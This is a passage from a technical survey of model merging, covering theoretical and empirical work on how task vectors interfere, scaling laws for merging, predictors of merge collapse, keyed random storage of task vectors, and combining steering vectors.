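The limit depends entirely on the threshold $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 3% of $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, the limit is six experts, and if it is 0.1%, the limit is 32. Lower variance isn't necessarily an improvement, because when experts are uncorrelated, variance falls as averaging shrinks every expert's changes towards zero.

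The Gaussian width enters in a separate argument about diminishing returns. It measures how far a set extends in a random direction, on average. Wang, Xu and colleagues apply it to the set of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss of the fully merged model. Near that model, the set is approximately an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where the loss rises slowly and short where it rises steeply. If $\kappa_k$ is the steepness along the $k$-th axis, the width is about $\sqrt{2\epsilon\sum_k 1/\kappa_k}$. They then assume that each expert adds one axis, so that $M$ experts give

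$$w_M \approx \sqrt{2\epsilon\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{1}{\kappa_k}}$$

They conclude that each expert adds less width than the one before, because a square root flattens out as its argument grows. This follows if all the axes are about equally steep. But they say that the early experts cover the steepest directions and later ones cover flatter ones, which makes the terms $1/\kappa_k$ grow. If the first two terms are 1 and 4, the width rises from 1 to 2.24 (leaving out the constant factor), so the second expert adds more than the first. They also give no reason why an expert should correspond to exactly one axis, or why a larger set of good weights should mean better performance.

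The proof of a further theorem shows that, beyond some point, the remaining non-zero changes could be left out without raising the loss much. It doesn't show that including them makes performance decline, which is what the theorem is meant to show.

The experiments do show that performance levels off. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained ten experts from a Gemma model with two billion weights using LoRA, a method that restricts each weight change to a few directions. They merged between two and ten of them with GENOME, a search procedure that recombines experts and keeps the mixtures with the best scores:

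| Experts | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Common sense (CSQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.3 | 11.8 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 15.8 | 70.4 |
| 6 | 55.5 | 15.8 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 55.5 | 15.5 | 70.1 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 15.4 | 69.9 |

Most of the gain had appeared by the fourth expert. Most of the later declines are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence that extra experts do harm. The early jump may also reflect which experts were added at that point.

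A second experiment merged experts for physics, chemistry, biology, finance and medicine. The physics expert alone scored 50.6 for writing physics titles, and merging it with the chemistry and biology experts raised the score to 56.7. Adding the medicine expert last lowered this score by one point in Gemma but raised it by 0.8 points in a Llama model. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in Gemma to overlap between finance and medicine.

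### The merging scaling law

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found that loss keeps falling as experts are added, but by less each time. They built 10,506 merged models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using up to nine experts for mathematics, science and code. For each number of experts, they averaged the cross-entropy over all possible choices of experts, or over a random sample of choices for the larger models. The averages closely followed

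$$L(M) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{M+b}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the floor that the loss approaches, $A$ sets the size of the possible gain, and $b$ is a small correction. Typically, five experts achieved 85% of the total improvement and six achieved 90%. Larger models had lower floors. With eight experts in a 32-billion-weight model, four merging methods, including TIES and DARE, differed by at most 2%.

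Their theory explains the formula by the way an average behaves. Each expert gets the coefficient $c/M$, where $c$ is fixed, so the merged change is $c$ times the mean of a sample of task vectors. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all possible task vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The sample mean varies around $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma/M$. If $H$ is the curvature at the pre-trained weights, this variation adds an average loss of

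$$\frac{c^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)}{2M}$$

The floor is approximately the loss of a model with exactly $c\mu$ added to its weights. Adding experts therefore lowers the expected loss by bringing the merged change closer to the average task vector.

### Why one curve flattens and the other keeps falling

The two papers largely describe the same mathematical effect. Without the correction $b$, the scaling law predicts that the $M$-th expert lowers the loss by $A/(M(M-1))$. In the paper by Wang, Xu and colleagues, the variance falls by $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/(M(M-1))$, which depends on $M$ in the same way. Wang, Xu and colleagues derive a limit from this shrinking gain by requiring a minimum improvement, while Wang, Gu and colleagues describe the whole curve. Cross-entropy can also keep falling slightly after accuracy has stopped rising, especially when accuracy varies between runs.

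The two curves also measure different things. Wang, Xu and colleagues report the accuracy of particular mixtures optimised by a search. Wang, Gu and colleagues average over choices of experts, many of which leave out the expert for the task being tested. Neither curve directly shows how well a merged model keeps a particular expert's abilities.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are nine experts, each with no effect at all on the other experts' tasks, and an engineer averages $M$ of them. If the expert for task $i$ is always included, its change has strength $1/M$, and the merged model loses a share $(1-1/M)^2$ of the improvement on that task. Averaged over all choices of $M$ experts, the lost share is $7/9 + 1/(9M)$:

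| Experts averaged | Share lost if the task's expert is included | Share lost, averaged over all choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 89% |
| 3 | 44% | 81% |
| 5 | 64% | 80% |
| 9 | 79% | 79% |

The loss on a task whose expert is present rises with each added task vector, while the average loss falls as the scaling law describes. Dilution alone causes both trends, since this example has no interference. Neither trend is therefore evidence of whether task vectors interfere.

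### What plays the part of $N$

In the crosstalk formula $s = \sqrt{N/M}$, every vector keeps its full strength, and the noise from the others grows as their number increases. Task arithmetic with a fixed $\lambda$ works the same way. Since $q$ compares squared effects, its counterpart in crosstalk theory is $1/s^2$. If the other $M-1$ vectors act independently on task $i$, then

$$q \approx \frac{M-1}{N_i}, \qquad N_i = \frac{\tau_i^\top H_i\tau_i}{\text{average of } \tau_j^\top H_i\tau_j}$$

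So $N_i$ is the number of other task vectors whose combined effect on task $i$'s loss would match the effect of task $i$'s own vector. It replaces the number of dimensions $N$.

$N_i$ can be far smaller than the number of weights. Suppose the vectors for other tasks are random and have the same length as $\tau_i$. Suppose also that task $i$'s loss depends equally on $r$ out of $d$ weight directions, and that $\tau_i$ lies within those $r$. Then $N_i = d/r$. With seven billion weights and a million sensitive directions, $N_i$ is 7,000, which would make crosstalk negligible for any realistic number of tasks. If instead all the tasks use the same inputs and change the same directions, $N_i$ is close to 1 regardless of the model's size.

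Störk finds that the same ratio, $d/r$, limits how many tasks fit when each occupies $r$ feature directions of its own. In 24 dimensions, with two directions per task, 12 tasks fit, and adding more causes unavoidable loss. This limit comes from running out of orthogonal directions, whereas $s$ describes how crosstalk gradually builds up between random ones.

By contrast, neither the bound of Wang, Xu and colleagues nor the merging scaling law is a crosstalk bound. The bound contains a variance, a correlation and a chosen threshold, but not the number of dimensions. The scaling law contains a term that shrinks as experts are added, whereas crosstalk grows as vectors are added at fixed strength. Averaging $M$ vectors divides both signal and crosstalk by $M$, which leaves their ratio $s$ unchanged, so $s$ can't be inferred from a limit on how many vectors are useful to average.

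Some evidence suggests that real task vectors don't act independently. *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (2025) found that, in an image model, the merged task vector became concentrated in fewer directions as more tasks were added. Shared components would produce this pattern, because they grow in proportion to $M$ while independent ones grow only as $\sqrt{M}$. If a shared component affects task $i$'s loss, $q$ grows as $M^2$ instead of $M$. One could measure this by keeping $\tau_i$ at full strength, adding the other vectors one at a time without averaging, and recording the loss on task $i$.

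## Predicting which task vectors interfere

The ratio $N_i$ from the previous section would help predict which task vectors will interfere before models are merged, but calculating it requires data from each task and the curvature of its loss. Overlap between task vectors is easier to calculate because it needs only the weights. Whether overlap predicts interference depends on which of two largely separate problems is meant. The merged model's outputs may differ from the sum of the individual task vectors' effects, or the model may stop working altogether.

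### An additive prediction

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* measures how far the combined effect of two task vectors differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers fine-tuned language models on tasks such as mathematics, code, instruction following and safety, with three training runs per task. They gave the same prompt to four versions of a model: the original, one with task vector A, one with task vector B, and one with both.

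A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If two task vectors act independently, their changes to the logits add up:

$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_A + \ell_B - \ell_0$$

For probabilities, this means multiplying the two single-task predictions and dividing by the original one. Suppose a model must answer yes or no:

| Model | Odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
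|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| With vector A | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| With vector B | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Additive prediction for both | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Merged model | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The interaction ratio compares the merged model's distance from this prediction with its distance from the original model:

$$R = \frac{\text{JSD}(p_{AB},\,p_{\text{add}})}{\text{JSD}(p_{AB},\,p_0)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the example, the two divergences are 0.0029 and 0.0507, so their ratio $R$ is 5.7%. The researchers averaged each divergence over 60 prompts and 36 combinations of strengths before dividing. They looked only at the first token of the reply.

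Longer task vectors look less additive, even if only their length changes. For small changes, each vector's effect on the logits is proportional to its length, while the interaction is proportional to the product of both lengths. When logit differences are small, the divergence grows with their square. Doubling both vectors therefore multiplies the numerator of $R$ by 16 and the denominator by 4, so $R$ quadruples. To remove this effect, the researchers rescaled each model's task vectors to their median length.

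### Random and learned vectors

The researchers combined the code vector with several others in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Combined with the code vector | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | 0.1–0.5% |
| Mathematics vector | 2.5% |
| Safety vector | 8.5% |
| Code vector from another training run | 9.3% |

The learned vectors' ratios are for code prompts, and the range for random vectors covers four kinds of prompt.

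The result for random vectors fits crosstalk theory, in which a random vector barely affects any particular readout, but it is weak evidence that effects add. If a random change to the weights does almost nothing, the merged model behaves like the code model, which is also what additivity predicts. The ratio is then close to zero because there is only one effect to measure.

Learned vectors don't fit the theory because they interact far more than expected from their overlaps. The 18 task vectors for this model, from six tasks with three runs each, had a participation ratio of 16.7, close to the 18 of perfectly orthogonal vectors. On average, vectors from two runs on the same task overlapped by only 0.018 more than vectors from different tasks. If these vectors behaved like random ones with the same overlaps, every pair should have had a similarly small ratio.

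The researchers had expected two runs on the same task to combine almost additively. They suggest that the high ratio partly reflects curvature, because adding a second code vector pushes the model further in the same direction. This direction is probably in the activations rather than the weights, since the two weight changes are nearly orthogonal but could have similar effects on the activations, much as hundreds of orthogonal steering vectors could make a model write code. The second vector may then change the output less than the first.

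### The same vectors on different prompts

The main comparison in the study is the ratio for code with safety minus the ratio for code with mathematics, in percentage points:

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | not tested |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | not tested |

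No single number can describe how much two task vectors interfere, which is expected if a weight change acts only through the inputs those weights receive.

On mathematics prompts, the two merged models departed unequally from additivity despite the near-zero difference. In the 1.5B model, the divergence from the additive prediction was 2.4 times as large with the safety vector as with the mathematics vector. But the model with the safety vector had also moved 2.3 times as far from the original, so the ratio of divergence to distance moved was about 3% for both. On code prompts, the corresponding factors were 4.7 and 1.4. The near-zero difference also depends on measuring only the first token. Over complete reference solutions to a public set of mathematics problems, the difference was 1.9 points.

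On safety prompts, the difference was largest in the smallest Qwen model. On the other three kinds of prompt, it was largest in the 7B model. Crosstalk theory predicts less interference in a larger space, other things being equal. However, the researchers matched the vectors' lengths only within each model size, so the 7B vectors may have had stronger effects, which would raise the ratio. LoRA did not cause the differences, because fully fine-tuned versions of the smallest model still showed differences of 4.4 points on code prompts and 3.0 on instructions.

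### Predicting unseen pairs

Before training models for summarisation and translation, the researchers used the first four tasks to predict how the new ones would combine. They expected high interaction ratios when either new task was paired with safety or instruction following, and low ones when it was paired with mathematics. Averaged over six kinds of prompt, the four pairs predicted to be high had ratios of 9.4% to 16.6%, and the two predicted to be low had ratios of 6.1% and 8.5%. All eight comparisons between a high pair and a low pair therefore matched the prediction.

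The eight correct predictions are weaker statistical evidence than they appear, because the comparisons reuse the same fine-tuned models and so are not independent. The researchers therefore tested every way of swapping the labels of the four original tasks. There are only 12 distinct arrangements, and only the real one had eight correct comparisons. The p-value is therefore 1/12, or 0.083, the lowest possible with this design.

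The predictions were also coarse. All eight comparisons were correct on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but only four were correct on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts. Pairs with code were predicted to fall in the middle, but the high pairs exceeded them in only five of eight comparisons. The predictions were based on what the tasks were and how similar pairs had behaved. Summaries of the weights and of the similarity between training datasets did not predict the results for unseen pairs.

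### What the training template hides

Developers often fine-tune a model with a fixed template around each instruction, and then test it with the same template. The researchers took 60 public code prompts and presented them in three formats:

| Format | Difference between the two pairs |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | +6.9 points |
| Alpaca template, used in fine-tuning | +0.3 points |
| ChatML template, not used in fine-tuning | +12.5 points |

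They had predicted that the difference would shrink in both templates.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a companion study, traced the drop to the ratio's denominator, which is the merged model's divergence from the original. Fine-tuning had taught the models how to reply after the Alpaca template, so the task vectors changed the next token much more there. The denominator rose about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the numerator, the merged model's divergence from the additive prediction, did not shrink. An interaction of 0.002, for example, is 8% of the smaller denominator but only 0.6% of the larger one.

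A merged model can therefore look almost perfectly additive in the training template and much less so on other prompts. Anyone testing a merge should use the formats its users will use, and report both divergences as well as their ratio. The template doesn't always make a merge look better. When Zhu merged six task vectors instead of two, the ratio in the same template rose from 0.003 to 0.82.

A merged model might do better than the additive prediction, so a departure from additivity is not necessarily damage. On two programming benchmarks, the researchers measured how far the merged models' scores departed from the sum of the separate changes. The difference between the two pairs was 4.1 points on one benchmark (95% interval −2.4 to 12.6) and −0.1 on the other. These results are consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

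### Why some merges collapse

Zhu also tested whether the interaction is what breaks a merged model. At each layer, the interaction is the part of the activation that the two task vectors do not produce separately:

$$I = h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_0$$

Subtracting $I$ from the merged model's activation leaves exactly the additive prediction for that layer. In a working merge of code and safety, doing this at one layer reduced the interaction ratio by about 19%, averaged over five depths. It worked only in the later layers. After an early subtraction, the interaction returned almost completely because the remaining layers' weights still contained both task vectors.

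In merges that had collapsed, removing the interaction left the code score unchanged in the small model and recovered at most 4% of the lost performance in the 7B model. The model still failed even when Zhu kept the activations at the additive prediction throughout, so the combined separate effects of the task vectors were enough to break it. This resembles the limit on total steering strength, where several steering vectors can together break the output even if they do not interfere with one another.

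The interaction ratio is therefore a poor guide to which merging method works best. When Zhu used a common reference, the ratio differed by at most 0.015 between four methods in the collapsed merges, although the methods' behavioural scores differed by 0.6 or more. Comparing the merged model's hidden states with those of the single-task models ranked the methods correctly. But this requires building and running the merged model, so it can't replace a prediction from the weights.

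### The case for geometric predictors

A more detailed measure than overlap is singular task interference, which Crisostomi describes. It starts with a singular value decomposition, which splits the weight change in one layer into parts. Each part responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction with a certain strength. With all the tasks' output directions as the columns of $U$, their input directions as the columns of $V$, and their strengths in $\Sigma$, the measure is

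$$\text{STI} = \left\|(U^\top U - I)\,\Sigma\,(V^\top V - I)\right\|_1$$

where the norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries. This can reveal conflicts that overlap misses. Suppose one task's change multiplies two input features by 2 and 1, and another's multiplies them by 1 and −2. The dot product of the two changes is $2 - 2 = 0$, although both use the same inputs and outputs and disagree about the second feature. Singular task interference is large in this case.

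However, the measure is zero whenever all the output directions are orthogonal, even if the tasks share their inputs. One task's change can still act at full strength on another task's text in that case, as in the earlier single-layer example.

In merges of 8, 14 and 20 image models, accuracy was higher when singular task interference was lower. Crisostomi lowered the interference by making the directions for different tasks orthogonal, so the result supports orthogonalizing as a way to improve merges but doesn't show that the measure can identify compatible tasks beforehand. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (Wang, Zou and Li, 2026) also supports a way to improve merges without showing how to predict which tasks are compatible. Separating directions that all tasks use about equally from those that a few tasks dominate improved 42 of 44 combinations of model and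 merging method.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* reports a case in which task vectors with little overlap merged successfully. The researchers trained one Qwen3-8B model on easy tasks for a digital assistant and another on harder ones. The overlap between the task vectors was 0.06 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for random vectors of the same form and about 0.8 for two stages of the same training run. Two merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5% of 168 test tasks, and a model trained on both sets of tasks completed 16.1%.

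This is only an example of what overlap would predict, because the experiment used one pair of models with one training run each. It included no pair with a large overlap for comparison, and the test was too small to detect a difference of a few points. With partial credit, the merged models scored 0.45 and 0.46, significantly below the jointly trained model's 0.54.

Evidence from image models is conflicting. In one experiment, increasing the overlap between task vectors while keeping single-task performance constant made the merged model collapse. Another study found that overlap correlated only weakly with the benefit of merging, and noted that two task vectors can share their most important directions even if their total overlap is small.

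### Predicting collapse

The most successful advance predictions come from Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. Their score uses the variance of the task vectors at each weight. For $K$ models, it is

$$c\,\sqrt{\bar I / K}$$

where $\bar I$ is this variance averaged over the weights, and $c$ is a factor that multiplies the average task vector before it is added to the original model. They treat disagreement between models as noise, so the score estimates how much noise the merge adds.

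Of 22 merges from four model families, seven performed far worse than the original model and 15 did no serious harm. A threshold on the score identified five of the seven failures and raised no false alarms. Lee and colleagues also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before evaluating them and got 12 right. Predicting "harmless" every time would have gotten nine right, so their predictions improved on that baseline by catching three of the five failures.

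The score measures mainly how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. For two task vectors of length $L$ with overlap $\rho$, spread over $n$ weights, the variance is

$$\bar I = \frac{L^2(1-\rho)}{2n}$$

Raising the overlap from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score by only 5%, but doubling the length doubles the score. The highest score in the tests was more than 2,000 times the lowest. More overlap makes a merge look safer by this formula, whereas in crosstalk theory overlap causes the interference. Lee and colleagues found that the total squared size of the task vectors separated failed merges from harmless ones about as well as their variance did. Sign conflict, which TIES tries to resolve, was higher in the harmless merges than in the failed ones.

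Their other experiments also suggest that longer task vectors interfere more. Merging a mathematics model with a code model reduced the average score on six benchmarks from 68.0 to 49.5, but adding a third, instruction-tuned model brought it back to 68.6. The merging procedure shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest, so the third vector was probably short enough to make the other two harmless. In another test, they trained a Japanese model and a medical model for longer and at a higher learning rate. Each model improved in its own domain, but merging them went from harmless to destructive, as predicted.

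One of the two failures that the variance missed came from merging a code model with an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two task vectors were very similar, so their variance was low, yet the average score fell from 68.1 to 39.3. Disagreement between the models is an unlikely cause. With $c$ at one half, the merge applied only about half of a large change that both models shared, which the variance does not measure and which may have been enough to break the model.

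### The case against overlap

Geometric measures have been less successful at ranking ordinary pairs of task vectors. Cao, Ran and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B models with five methods. None of four measures of conflict between weight changes correlated significantly with the loss from merging. With 28 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so the result rules out a strong relation but not a modest one. Zhu found a correlation of 0.25 between overlap and the interaction ratio in nine unseen pairs. The accumulated size of the interaction inside the model had a higher correlation with the ratio, about 0.65, but even that is not significant with only nine pairs.

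Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each of several subjects, then compared two ways of merging the adapters. One method averaged their weight changes directly, and the other averaged their directions and lengths separately. The researchers expected the second method to do better if overlapping directions caused interference. But the two methods performed almost identically for every combination of two or three subjects, and neither overlap nor orthogonality predicted accuracy well.

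This is weaker evidence against overlap than it appears. Neither rule removes the overlap between adapters, so we can learn little about the overlap's effect from a tie between them. The merged Llama models also answered only about 0.5% of the questions correctly, and the merged Mistral models about 1.2%, so even a good predictor would have had almost no differences in score to predict.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues did correctly predict that the two rules would agree more closely as overlap increased. This follows almost directly from how the rules work, because under either rule the average of vectors that point in the same direction also points in that direction. Closer agreement between the rules does not indicate whether the merged model will perform well.

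Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, compared 28 measures calculated before merging two models. No single measure was a sufficient predictor, so they combined the measures. Subspace overlap and gradient alignment mattered consistently across merging methods. The finding about gradients is consistent with the quadratic formula for task interference. A gradient depends on a task's data and on how the loss responds to each weight, which the angle between two task vectors leaves out.

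## Storing task vectors under random keys

Learned task vectors interact far more than the random vectors that capacity theory assumes. In *RanDeS*, Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) therefore randomise the task vectors before adding them. They give each vector its own random key, which they later use to recover that vector from the sum. They aim to save storage by letting an operator who serves many fine-tuned versions of a model keep one sum instead of a full copy of each version.

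### Binding weights to a key

A key is a random orthogonal transformation $O_i$, meaning a rotation or reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles. Zhou and colleagues apply each task's key to its task vector and add the results. To run task $i$, they apply the inverse of its key to the whole sum and add the outcome to the pre-trained weights:

$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,O_i^{-1}\sum_j O_j\tau_j = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau_i + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i} O_i^{-1}O_j\,\tau_j$$

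The key and its inverse cancel for task $i$, so that task's vector comes back intact. Every other vector has gone through two unrelated keys and points in a random direction. In VSA terms, applying the keys is binding, adding the results is bundling, and the last term is crosstalk.

A general rotation of $d$ weights takes about $d^2$ numbers to describe, far more than the models themselves contain. Zhou and colleagues therefore use two kinds of key that need less storage. One flips the signs of randomly chosen columns in each matrix of weight changes. This is the binding operation from the currency example, multiplication by +1 or −1, except that all the entries in a column share a sign. The other shuffles the changes among layers of the same type. A random seed can regenerate either key, so each further task adds almost nothing to the storage. However, the sum must be stored separately from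 the pre-trained weights, so the total is twice the storage of a single model.

A single neuron with four inputs shows what the signs do. Suppose task A changes its weights by (3, 1, 2, 2) and task B by (1, 3, 2, 2). With the keys + − + − for A and + + − − for B, the stored sum is (4, 2, 0, −4). Multiplying it by A's key gives the last row:

| Weight change | Entries | Change in output for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) |
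|---|---|---|
| Task A alone | (3, 1, 2, 2) | 8 |
| Plain sum of A and B | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 16 |
| Recovered with A's key | (4, −2, 0, 4) | 6 |

B's contribution has the same length in both sums. It adds 8 to the output in the plain sum, but with the keys its entries partly cancel, so it subtracts only 2.

### Many models in one set of weights

The sign keys come from *Superposition of many models into one*, in which Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored whole models instead of task vectors. They pointed out that applying a key to a layer's weights has the same effect as applying it to the layer's input, since $(WC_k)x = W(C_kx)$. A stored model's key makes the input match that model's weights and appear random relative to the other models' weights. Task vectors interfere because one task's weight changes respond to another task's inputs, and the keys address this cause.

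Cheung and colleagues trained a small network on 50 tasks in sequence, using a new key for each. Every task was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged in a different way. At the end, accuracy on the last ten tasks averaged 97.6% with sign keys and 61.8% without keys. In a network with 2,048 units per hidden layer, accuracy on the first task barely changed while the network learned the other 49. Narrower networks forgot more, as crosstalk theory predicts.

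Cheung and colleagues' noise analysis matches the earlier crosstalk formula, where the number of dimensions is the number of inputs to the layer. They did not work out how many models a network can hold, but they expected it to depend on the network's architecture and the tasks.

### How well recovery works

Zhou and colleagues apply the keys after training, and only to the changes from a shared pre-trained model. They tested CLIP on image classification and two language models, Flan-T5 and GPT-2, on language-understanding tasks. The table gives average scores in percent, with both kinds of key combined:

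| Model | Tasks | Pre-trained | Plain task arithmetic | With keys | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 8 | 48.2 | 69.8 | 89.9 | 90.3 |
| CLIP, larger | 8 | 64.5 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| CLIP, larger | 20 | 65.2 | 73.8 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | 75.7 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Flan-T5 with LoRA | 8 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 82.0 |

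Plain task arithmetic dropped ten points when the number of image tasks rose from 8 to 20, while the keyed version dropped less than one. The keyed version also stored the 20 models in a ninth of the space needed for separate copies.

The comparison with plain task arithmetic favors the keyed method, because it selects the right task vector for each test, while the plain sum uses the same weights for every task. TALL-masks is a fairer comparison, because it stores a mask for each task that selects the relevant weights from the merged vector. It scored 93.2% on the 20 image tasks, so much of the keyed method's advantage over the plain sum may come from using the task's identity. But TALL-masks needed about three times as much storage as the keyed method.

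GPT-2 is the exception, losing more than five points. Sign flips alone reached only 71.3%, barely better than plain addition, while shuffling layers alone reached 76.7%. In the smaller CLIP model, sign flips reached 89.6% and layer shuffling 81.3%. Sign flips may do worse in GPT-2 because they leave the size of every input entry unchanged. If a few very large entries dominate the input, as they do in some language models, there are too few large terms for them to cancel out. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

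They tested whether keys must preserve length by replacing the signs with random numbers from a normal distribution in the smaller CLIP model. Accuracy was much lower. The recovery formula suggests why. The wanted vector still comes back intact, because multiplying and then dividing by the same number cancels, but each column of an unwanted vector is multiplied by the ratio of two random numbers. This ratio exceeds 10 in absolute value for about 6% of columns, so a few columns can outweigh everything else.

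### Why so much noise does so little harm

The vector recovered with the right key is mostly noise. Suppose eight task vectors all have length $L$. The keys preserve the lengths of the seven unwanted ones and make them nearly orthogonal, so the noise has length

$$\sqrt{7L^2} = \sqrt{7}\,L \approx 2.6\,L$$

The recovered vector therefore has an overlap of only $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35, with the wanted one. With 20 tasks, the noise is 4.4 times as long as the wanted vector.

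The estimate is reasonable even though real task vectors differ in length. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) reports the lengths of task vectors for the same eight image tasks in two other versions of CLIP. In one version they range from 1.8 to 3.0, so the noise would be 2.0 times as long as the longest vector and 3.7 times as long as the shortest. The noise is therefore large compared with the changes from fine-tuning, but it is small compared with the pre-trained weights. Each task vector is less than 1% as long as the vector of those weights, and the noise from seven task vectors would be about 1.4% as long.

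Zhou and colleagues attribute their results to keys removing overlap between the task vectors, which shortens the unwanted part. This effect is probably too small to be the main one. If every pair of task vectors had an overlap of 0.1, the seven unwanted vectors would have a combined length of $3.3L$ without keys, and keys would shorten it by only a fifth. Their tests also show that overlap doesn't fully explain the results. For traffic signs, shuffling the layers at random left more overlap than moving each layer's changes one position deeper, yet gave better accuracy.

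The direction of the noise relative to a layer's inputs matters more. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, measured how much the input directions of eight CLIP models overlap. For each matrix, Xia took the 16 input directions to which a task's weight change responds most strongly. On average, 17.9% of the squared length of one task's directions lay within the space spanned by another task's 16. Random directions would give 16/768, or 2.1%, in a layer with 768 inputs.

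These figures allow a rough estimate of the unwanted output. Suppose that each weight change responds equally to its 16 directions and ignores all others, that all the changes are equally long, and that their effects on the output are unrelated. For an input along task $i$'s main directions, the seven other changes then produce the following:

| How the vectors are added | Length of unwanted weights, relative to wanted | Size of unwanted output, relative to wanted |
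|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 2.6 | $\sqrt{7 \times 0.179} = 1.12$ |
| With fully random keys | 2.6 | $\sqrt{7 \times 0.021} = 0.38$ |

The keys cut the unwanted output to a third without shortening the unwanted weights. By the same calculation, a single vector half as long as the wanted one would produce an unwanted output of 0.5 if it responded to exactly the same inputs, which is more than seven full-length vectors produce under random keys. The keys raise $N_i$, the term used in plain task arithmetic for the number of unwanted vectors that would match the wanted one's effect, from about 6 to 48.

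An unwanted output of 0.38 is still considerable, but these tests mostly require the model to choose among a few answers, and that choice tolerates noise much as cleanup in a VSA does.

Keyed storage works less well when a task needs the whole stored vector. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used keys to store several compressed images in one vector and trained a network to remove the noise after recovery. A single readout picks up little of the noise, as in the crosstalk formula, but reconstructing an image requires all the entries and therefore includes the noise at its full length.

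At equal storage per image, keyed storage reconstructed images with less error than ordinary compression in 73% of settings when two images shared a vector, but in only 24% when eight did. Exact recovery is impossible in general because several unrestricted vectors contain more independent numbers than the single vector that stores them.

### One task at a time

Applying one inverse key to the stored sum restores one task vector and leaves the other seven as noise. An operator who wants several tasks at once could apply several inverse keys separately and add the results. For tasks $i$ and $j$, this gives $\tau_i + \tau_j$ plus 14 noise terms. The two restored vectors are back in their original directions, so they interfere with each other as they would in plain addition. Recovering all eight vectors gives the plain sum plus 56 noise terms with a combined length of about $\sqrt{56}\,L$, or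 $7.5L$, so the keys add noise without removing any of the original interference.

The same problem rules out random keys for steering several behaviours together. A key would turn a steering vector into a random direction that later layers barely respond to. An ordinary transformer has no step that applies the inverse key, and applying it to the whole residual stream would restore the steering vector but scramble the representation of the text. For a reply to be both honest and brief, both vectors must act on the same activations in directions that the model already uses. Switching keys between requests works when each request needs only one task, but it cannot steer several behaviours in the same reply.

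Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a similar gap exists between representing features and computing with them. They study networks that compute many new features from existing ones, such as whether two particular features are both present. Representing $m$ features can take as few as about $\log m$ neurons, but computing $m$ new ones takes at least about $\sqrt{m\log m}$. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is 20 neurons compared with about 4,500. These bounds apply even when only a few features are active at a time, so they do not give a limit for steering. They do show that a space may store far more vectors than a network can use.

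Without keys, a merge has to reduce interference by changing the task vectors themselves. Xia removes the part of each task's weight change that lies in the other tasks' main input directions, then adds what remains. On eight image tasks, the merged model reached 89.5%, compared with 75.2% for plain task arithmetic. But on language tasks in RoBERTa-large, the method did worse than plain task arithmetic, although the overlap between input directions was similar, at 14.2%. Two tasks may share a direction because the same weight change helps both, in which case the method discards a useful change.

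## Methods for combining steering vectors with less interference

Researchers have tried to reduce interference between steering vectors by removing their overlap, applying fewer of them at each token, adding them at different layers, or replacing addition with a trained procedure.

### Removing overlap

The usual way to make vectors orthogonal is the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first vector whole and subtracts from each later one the component it shares with the vectors before it. Suppose the sycophancy vector is (1, 0) and the warmth vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6:

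| Vectors added | Sum | Push towards sycophancy | Push towards warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original vectors | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sycophancy whole, warmth reduced to (0, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1.24 |
| Warmth whole, sycophancy reduced to (0.64, −0.48) | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |

The result depends on the order, and the last two sums are 24 degrees apart. Only the vector left unchanged steers its behaviour by exactly the intended amount.

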